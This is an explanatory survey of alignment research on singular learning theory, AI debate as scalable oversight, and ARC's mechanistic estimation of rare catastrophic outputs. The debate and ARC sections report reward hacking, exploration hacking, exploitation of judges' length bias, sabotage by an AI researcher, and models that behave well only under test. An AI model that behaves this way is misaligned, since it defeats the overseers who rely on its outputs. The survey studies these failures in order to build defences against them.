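| Changes in the measured shape of the loss accompany changes in what a network computes | Measured in some networks |
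| Such measurements can detect or prevent dangerous behaviour in advanced AI | Hope |

The theorems are about Bayesian learning, so no theorem connects the agenda to alignment. In its first progress report, Timaeus was uncertain whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic models and whether anyone could estimate its quantities at a large enough scale.

### Estimating λ in trained networks

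In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), Watanabe showed how to estimate λ from random samples of parameter settings, without resolving any singularities. But training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss, so Edmund Lau, Murfet and colleagues defined a *local* learning coefficient, which counts only settings near the trained one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) states the definition as the same volume law restricted to a small ball.

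Their estimator draws settings w with probability proportional to e^(−tK(w)) for some large t, with an extra term that keeps them near the trained network. It then multiplies their average excess loss by t. This works exactly in the simplest cases, where the average of tK is 1/2 for K = w² and 1/4 for K = w⁴, whatever t is. Researchers draw the samples by repeatedly taking small training steps, adding random noise and pulling the weights back towards their starting point.

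In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues used the estimates to follow the training of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Liam Carroll, a co-author, reports that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt emerged in discrete stages, which the researchers could find from the local geometry of the loss. Their language model, which had about 3 million parameters, learned common pairs of words first, then longer phrases, and later the components that let it continue a sequence it had seen before.

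### Susceptibilities

A single number can show that something has changed in a network, but not what. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a more detailed measurement called a *susceptibility*, which estimates how some property of the network would respond if one training example had more weight. Let φ be the property, ℓ the loss on the example, and L the average loss. The susceptibility is

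χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where the covariance is over sampled settings near the trained one. Suppose φ is the loss on a set of difficult questions. If the sampled networks that do well on the example also tend to do well on those questions, χ is negative, and giving the example more weight should reduce φ. For a Bayesian learner this is exact for very small changes in weight.

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, where it separated groups of components whose functions they already knew. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues applied it to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They measured how each attention head, a component that carries information between positions in a text, responds to 780,000 examples, each a word or symbol in context. The responses formed 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication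 and for italics fell in different clusters, while the variable names h, u and y fell in the same cluster when they followed a multiplication sign. About half the clusters (259) matched features that sparse autoencoders, another interpretability method, had found in a related model. The clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but new searches of those larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters.

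One can also run the calculation backwards, starting from a desired change and solving for how much weight to give each training example. *Patterning* (2026) did this in small transformers, choosing which of two algorithms a network would learn when both solved the training task. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) then applied the method to a practical problem in a 9-billion-parameter *reward model*, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, even when a shorter answer is correct.

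Wang and colleagues used a benchmark whose easy questions reward this bias and whose hard questions penalise it. They calculated weights for 74,508 training pairs that should worsen performance on the easy questions and improve it on the hard ones, and retrained the model. A second, more detailed target set separate goals for five subjects. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, in per cent:

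| Test | Original | First target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2, another benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The first target greatly reduced the bias but did not make the model more accurate overall. It also lowered accuracy by 44 points on the easy version of harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. When they restored the normal weight of those pairs, the drop shrank to 13 points. Being able to find and test such a cause may be worth more for alignment than the benchmark gain.

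The same weights, without recalculation, also raised accuracy on the hard questions in other models. The gains were 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but only 2.8 points in a model with a different architecture.

Patterning has strong competitors on this task. A method that switches off formatting features inside the network gained up to 13.2 points on other reward models, close to patterning's 14.2. That method needs no retraining, whereas calculating the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 GPU hours. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 40 million preference pairs scores 93.5% on the hard questions, far better than either. Patterning's advantage is that it needs no new data and applies to any bias that a benchmark can measure.

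### Is training Bayesian?

Developers train networks by following the slope of the loss from one starting point to one final setting of the weights, not by Bayesian inference. Timaeus's researchers respond by treating the neighbourhood of a trained network as a small Bayesian model. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defends this approach mainly by citing experiments in which it gave useful results.

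*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility is an average over sampled settings, which differs from what a network does when its training continues. The retraining experiments partly answer this, because Wang and colleagues used ordinary training and the model changed in the intended direction. But the changes in weight were far too large for the theorem to cover. In the first experiment, about 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They describe their success with such large changes as an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the theory.

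### What the estimates measure

Watanabe's formula applies in the limit of unlimited data. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the formula's errors for a network with very many parameters can be enormous at any realistic amount of data. Sampling adds further errors. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality the main limitation of their method, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good theoretical control over how closely the samples follow the intended distribution.

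An independent team, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), tested both problems in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* describes how the model learns to close nested brackets. The team first removed parts of the network and observed the effect, which let them identify 26 components that close the brackets. They then measured the loss around all of the model's 144 components at 154 points during training.

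When the steepness of the loss around a component changed, the network's dependence on that component tended to change too (median rank correlation 0.51), though much of this correlation came from a trend that all the components shared. At the end of training, ranking the components by estimated λ gave an order similar to ranking them by the effect of removing them (correlation 0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

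Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampling method moves each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back hard enough to prevent this makes the samples depend almost entirely on the pull rather than the loss. When the team confined the samples to weights that preserved the predictions, ordinary curvature, meaning the second derivatives of the loss, accounted for nearly all of the estimate. Higher-order terms contributed about 0.03% in one representative test. The estimate also didn't settle on a single value, growing about sixteenfold when the team made the sampling a hundred times more sensitive to small changes in loss.

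These results suggest that at this scale researchers are measuring how many directions are steep, which does not require Hironaka's theorem. The results are still consistent with Watanabe's theorem, since a network with many flat directions is singular even if its loss is quadratic in the others. Better estimators may help. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes one that combines samples from several levels of sensitivity and corrects for how the estimate drifts between them.

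### Does λ explain generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the AI researcher Joar Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well. The value of λ depends on how a model's parameters encode its functions, so a function with a small λ need not be simple in any ordinary sense. For example, a + b³x and a³ + bx can both represent every straight line. For the constant function 1, λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 under the first encoding and 1 under the second. For the function x, these values are swapped. A Bayesian learner would therefore prefer different functions depending on the encoding, and the theory does not explain why real networks' encodings should favour functions that generalise.

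Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam replied that the theory does not yet establish everything people want from it, but that research on the missing explanation could be part of the same theory. The objection matters less for Timaeus's agenda, which mostly compares solutions within one architecture. But it does mean that a small λ is not evidence that a network has learned what its developers intended.

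### Scale and funding

The experiments have grown from models with 3 million parameters to models with 9 billion in about two years. Ji and colleagues note that others have applied the estimates to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Gordon and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated susceptibility analysis on frontier models. In 2026, Timaeus's leaders and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute founded a larger organisation, Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, with the rest conditional on hiring and computing needs.

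Even with more computing power, researchers would still have to decide what to aim for. Wang and colleagues could specify style bias easily because their benchmark varied the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. They expect it to be harder to separate good answers from flattery or from answers that exploit flaws in how a model is scored. Resolution accepts that singular learning theory cannot give the full picture, because it might provide the "knobs" for influencing a model's behaviour but not their settings. Resolution's founders look for the settings in methods that help people judge work they cannot check unaided, such as debate between AI systems.

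## Debate: interactive proofs applied to the oversight of AI

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check. Two systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, who only has to settle their final point of disagreement. The idea comes from complexity theory, where a weak computer can check the claims of a much stronger one by questioning it. Unlike singular learning theory, debate has theorems about oversight itself, though they concern idealised debaters and judges.

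### Work that nobody can check in full

Training an AI system on people's ratings works if the raters can recognise a good answer, even one they could not have written. It works less well for long legal contracts, an example given in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). A misplaced comma can cost millions, and nobody has time to check every passage of every contract a system writes during training. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI on such work *scalable oversight*.

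### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a *verifier* with limited computing power questions a *prover* who has unlimited power but may lie. The verifier asks about random points, so the prover cannot prepare for the questions.

Suppose the prover claims to know how many settings of x and y satisfy the formula "x or y". Arithmetisation turns the formula into the polynomial x + y − xy, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Its values at the four settings add up to 3. The verifier asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, written as a polynomial in x. The true answer is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3.

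A prover who claims that there are 4 solutions has to send a different polynomial, such as 2x + 1. The verifier picks a random number, say x = 5, where this polynomial equals 11. But at x = 5 the original polynomial is 5 − 4y, and its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to only 6. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the lie goes undetected only if the verifier picks the point where they cross. With n variables the verifier needs n rounds, whereas checking every setting would take 2ⁿ steps.

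Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. *IP* is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer but almost never of a wrong one. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more.

The verifier in the example relied on evaluating the formula at x = 5, a value that is neither true nor false. Nobody can do this with a human judge, because human opinions do not come from a known formula. Human judgement is more like an oracle, a black box that answers questions by an unknown method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false once computations can consult such an oracle. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore considers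 a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. Only relativising arguments apply here, although they were too weak to settle P versus NP.

### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the single prover with two competing AIs. Each AI answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both by having them play against each other. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

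Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, the judge can solve the problems in P. If one AI proposes solutions for the judge to check, they can solve the problems in NP. If a second AI can reply, the judge can settle whether some statement x holds up against every reply y. Each further turn adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. The proof uses a standard description of PSPACE as a two-player game and does not need arithmetisation.

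One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong, and Bob chooses a wrong one to pursue.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Alice's count for each half | True counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
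| 48–63 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 63 is prime. The judge sees that 63 = 7 × 9, so Alice loses. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ this way would take 100 rounds, although the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers. If Alice tells the truth throughout, Bob has no error to pursue.

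Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob has to know the correct count for each half to win the debate about primes. The fastest counting method cited in the 2018 proposal takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits. The PSPACE theorem doesn't account for these steps because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

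*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution to it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with a number x that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters know from a quick test that she is wrong, but no known efficient method finds the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into q ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that some range does contain a factor, but not which. If he has to guess in each of d rounds, he finds the error in only about one in q^d debates and loses nearly all the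 others, even though he is right that x is not prime.

### Doubly efficient debate

In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice avoids the problem by writing out every step of her argument. Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument is a computation of T steps, some of which consult human judgement, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. This version uses *cross-examination*, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing what the others have said.

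A second theorem allows for disagreement between people. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and excludes one because of a methodological flaw. She estimates a probability of three-quarters that a randomly chosen person would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. The theorem assumes that changing all such probabilities by at most ε changes the probability of the final conclusion by at most Kε, for some number K. The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate improves the odds.

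The number of judgements in this version grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although a Lean version of the theorem uses different constants.

The more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument, and a person must be able to check it all in principle. An AI system may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version would be far too long to write out.

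### Prover–estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. He only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to the size of his error. They repeat this for the subclaim she picked, and the last round compares Bob's estimate with human judgement.

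Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by at most 0.01. She gains almost nothing by hiding the error, so Bob doesn't have to find it.

The theorem has two parts, where d is the number of levels at which Alice divides her claim:

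- If Alice is honest and can answer every subclaim correctly, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is how often her answers are correct and η is a small allowance for error.

The first part also requires Alice's argument to be *stable*. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of studies support a drug. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. In a proof with ten steps that all have to be right, one error is enough to invalidate the proof, so ρ = 10.

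Stability determines how quickly debaters can learn. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, a debater guessing where an error lies would be right about once in 100,000 debates. If ρ is 4, about 1,000 debates are enough for a useful training signal. The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice knows only an unstable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

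The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, who had helped describe the locality barrier for hardness magnification, found and fixed the error with Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun.

Other theorists have returned to proofs with a single prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends doubly efficient interactive proofs to computations that query a black box. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* lets the verifier return an AI model to an earlier point in the conversation and ask a different question. One motive for this work is that debate needs at least one debater who argues for the truth, but oversight matters most when people cannot trust any of the models.

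### Finding good play through training

The theorems describe debaters who play well, and developers would have to train them to do so. In prover–estimator debate, the proof that Bob has a good strategy relies on repeatedly correcting his estimates against the truth, which would take exponential time. The theorem does not show that ordinary training would find the strategy. For this kind of reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory.

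A capable system might also resist training through *exploration hacking*, in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training never reinforces them. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from UK AISI, includes the problem of designing a protocol that provably prevents this.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate training directly. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise its solutions before the judge decided.

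| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, but it had a larger effect later in training. With the judge alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. This would matter on tasks without known answers, where developers could not tell when to stop training.

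The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew much longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left less room for good arguments. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. Their main comparison used a single round of criticism, so it did not test the repeated division into subclaims that makes the theorems powerful.

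### Judges who make systematic errors

The theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth. They can allow for random disagreement, but not for mistakes that most people share.

In early experiments, judges answered questions about a text that they could not read. Judges who saw a debate did better than those in a *consultancy*, where one adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in consultancies with a human adviser and a human judge arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Debate helped less consistently when the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

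In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used 507 human participants and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

| Judges and method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
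|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51 | 49 |
| People, debate | 41 | 58 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85 | 79 |

Debate clearly helped people, but individual judges were still wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time for guessing. The results for AI judges were mixed, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

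In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone could change a verdict. They showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening points. These changes moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary change of style might have less effect, but training debaters would also select for whatever sways the judge.

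The weighted vote suggests that several judges may be better than one. However, AISI warns that biases are highly correlated between people, and a vote cannot remove an error that most voters share.

The gap between debaters and judges may also widen. In 2025 Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games, including debate, at equal gaps in skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate succeeded most often, but that success rates fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

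### The safety case and the Alignment Project

Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what else AISI thinks would be needed. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI researcher inside an AI company, which might sabotage the company's work by reporting false results. The case rests on four claims:

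1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The complexity theorems mainly support the second claim, under their assumptions about judges and arguments. Kenton and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence for the first. The fourth is necessary because the prover–estimator theorem limits errors only on average. That guarantee can be enough when a company can repeat a suspicious experiment, but not when one wrong answer could cause a disaster.

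AISI says that all existing debate protocols are insufficient in some way. It has tried to attract researchers from other fields to this and related problems through the Alignment Project, a fund launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The fund's advisers include Shafi Goldwasser, one of the theorists who introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

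The announcement describes three projects, all from outside complexity theory. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. AISI planned another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme that year as unlikely.

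## Heuristic explanations: the Alignment Research Center's programme

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to analyse a neural network's weights to calculate how often the network will do something dangerous, without waiting for the danger to appear in a test. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, founded the centre in 2021. ARC looks for formal explanations of a network's behaviour that an algorithm, rather than a person, would read. It has good results for some networks with random weights, but does not yet know how to explain trained ones.

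### Events too rare to sample

If a system acts disastrously on one input in a billion, a developer needs about a billion tests to see it happen once. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions.

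This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, a catastrophe would have probability 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. ARC therefore needs rules for when to assume independence and when to drop that assumption.

### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes treating quantities as independent until an argument connects them, and then revising the estimate. Number theorists have long estimated the frequency of twin primes this way. A number near a million is prime with probability about 1/14. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is, both would be prime for about one n in 190. But when n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, and correcting for this and similar connections raises the estimate to about one in 145.

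Two logic gates show the same procedure. Let x, y and z be random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and consider the circuit

(x AND y) AND (y AND z).

1. Each inner gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4.
2. If the two gates are independent, the circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
3. But both gates use y. When the first outputs 1, y must be 1, so the second outputs 1 with probability 1/2.
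4. The revised estimate is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

This is exact, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1. The correction of 1/16 is the covariance of the two gates. In larger circuits, one can track such covariances from layer to layer.

An estimate of this kind, unlike a proof, can change whenever somebody finds another connection. Christiano and colleagues use the term *heuristic estimator* for an algorithm that turns a set of such arguments into an estimate. They left open whether one can accept all the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimates for circuits with shared inputs were reliably too low, it should already have raised them.

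### The no-coincidence conjecture

An argument can correct an estimate only if the network contains structure that explains the error. Timothy Gowers has suggested a similar principle for mathematics, that every apparently outrageous coincidence has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, he would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. A circuit on 60 bits has about a trillion inputs that end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. The expected number of such cases would be about a million, and the probability of none would be about 10^(−455,000). Some circuits do have none, for obvious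 reasons. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is an efficient checking algorithm for circuits like this of every size that meets two conditions. For every circuit with no such cases, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the algorithm accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

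The algorithm only has to recognise structure that could explain the coincidence. Suppose a circuit leaves its first 20 bits unchanged and scrambles the other 40. There is then about a 37% chance that no cases exist, so unless the algorithm can tell which of these circuits have none, it must accept them all. The 99% allows for circuits accepted by mistake. If the conjecture required 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever solutions to a problem are easy to check, there is also an easily checked proof when no solution exists. ARC, like most complexity theorists, believes that claim is false.

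ARC treats the conjecture as a test of its whole approach because trained networks also have a surprising property, which is that they perform their tasks far better than networks with random weights would. If circuits can have very surprising properties for no reason, networks may too. ARC says that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

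As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC could then fail this test but never conclusively pass it, although ARC might still find a checking algorithm that works.

The evidence so far is limited. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC reports that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. ARC also proved a version about counting triangles in graphs, but that version holds for too simple a reason to be much evidence about circuits. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

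Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They showed that wide, deep networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the nonlinear function in each unit averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this condition, but subtracting about 0.4 from its output fixes this. In their version, the coincidence to explain would be that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative.

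The motivation for the original version also rests on an unproved belief. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) notes that nobody has proved that random reversible circuits look random to every efficient observer, and that a proof would imply P ≠ NP. ARC needs only a much weaker consequence, that very few random circuits have the property. According to Dunbar and Aaronson, a 2025 theorem on the near-independence of these circuits' outputs already proves this.

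One reader objected that many mathematical facts have no short explanation, such as the fact that an arbitrary program never stops. ARC replied that such facts are usually not surprising enough to need one. Among 1,000 statements that each have a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true by luck. The circuit property, by contrast, has odds of 10^(−455,000). ARC's definition allows fewer than 10^70,000 circuits on 60 bits, so no circuit would be expected to have the property by luck. This answers the objection for ordinary coincidences, but the conjecture leaves open whether every extraordinary one has a short explanation.

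### Rare outputs in small transformers

ARC first tested the estimation of rare events on small language models. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton asked how often a transformer would choose a particular unlikely word or symbol next, given random text of a specified kind. These outputs had probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

They compared two types of method. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples those more often, and corrects for the oversampling. *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and uses its tail to estimate the rare probability, so it never needs an example of the output. Importance sampling was more accurate, but Hilton reports in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the methods that use the network's internals still beat ordinary sampling.

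This ranking is awkward for ARC, because importance sampling works only if one can find inputs that trigger the behaviour. *Competing with sampling* considers a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Developers would want to remove that behaviour without first finding the factors.

### Matching sampling at equal cost

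During 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same computing time. The algorithm may use an explanation about as long as the network. ARC requires the algorithm to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation cannot just contain the answer.

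The algorithm must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not extrapolate from the inputs it has checked to those it hasn't. Suppose a heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs that the algorithm checks. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic algorithm that found no explanation for these outputs would give 100/2ⁿ. This estimate makes sense for a network that might behave well only when somebody is testing it, though it seems unreasonable for an ordinary one.

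Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) met this standard for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which each unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Their method starts from the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. It tracks averages, then covariances, then higher-order *cumulants*, which measure connections among three or more values at once.

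For networks of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reach an error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes about n/ε², provided that ε is no larger than about 1/n and the nonlinear functions are polynomials. They tested it on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer:

| Hidden layers | Best methods compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
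| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The new method also had a large advantage for rare events. With the same computation, sampling could use 5,695 inputs, which would usually include no instance of an event with probability one in 570,000. The new method estimated such probabilities with a typical error of less than 30%. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

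*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson et al., 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas and estimating the permanents of random matrices. But none of these problems involves learned weights, so they need no explanation. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, following a network through training, to be much harder. ARC has made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained.

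On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a stronger form of the principle is false. Sampling's squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the total over all N is infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯ grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic method could always keep this total finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. This is possible for several problems, including random formulas, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle requires only that a mechanistic method match sampling, so the counterexample does not refute it.

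### From an estimate to a safer system

A personal account by one of ARC's researchers, Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, sets out in June 2026 how the centre hopes to use the theory. Developers would monitor training, record each new piece of structure as it forms, and use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. They would then train the model to reduce the estimate. The plan needs several things besides a good estimator:

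| Requirement | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match sampling | Available for wide random MLPs and some other random problems |
| A way to turn structure learned in training into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
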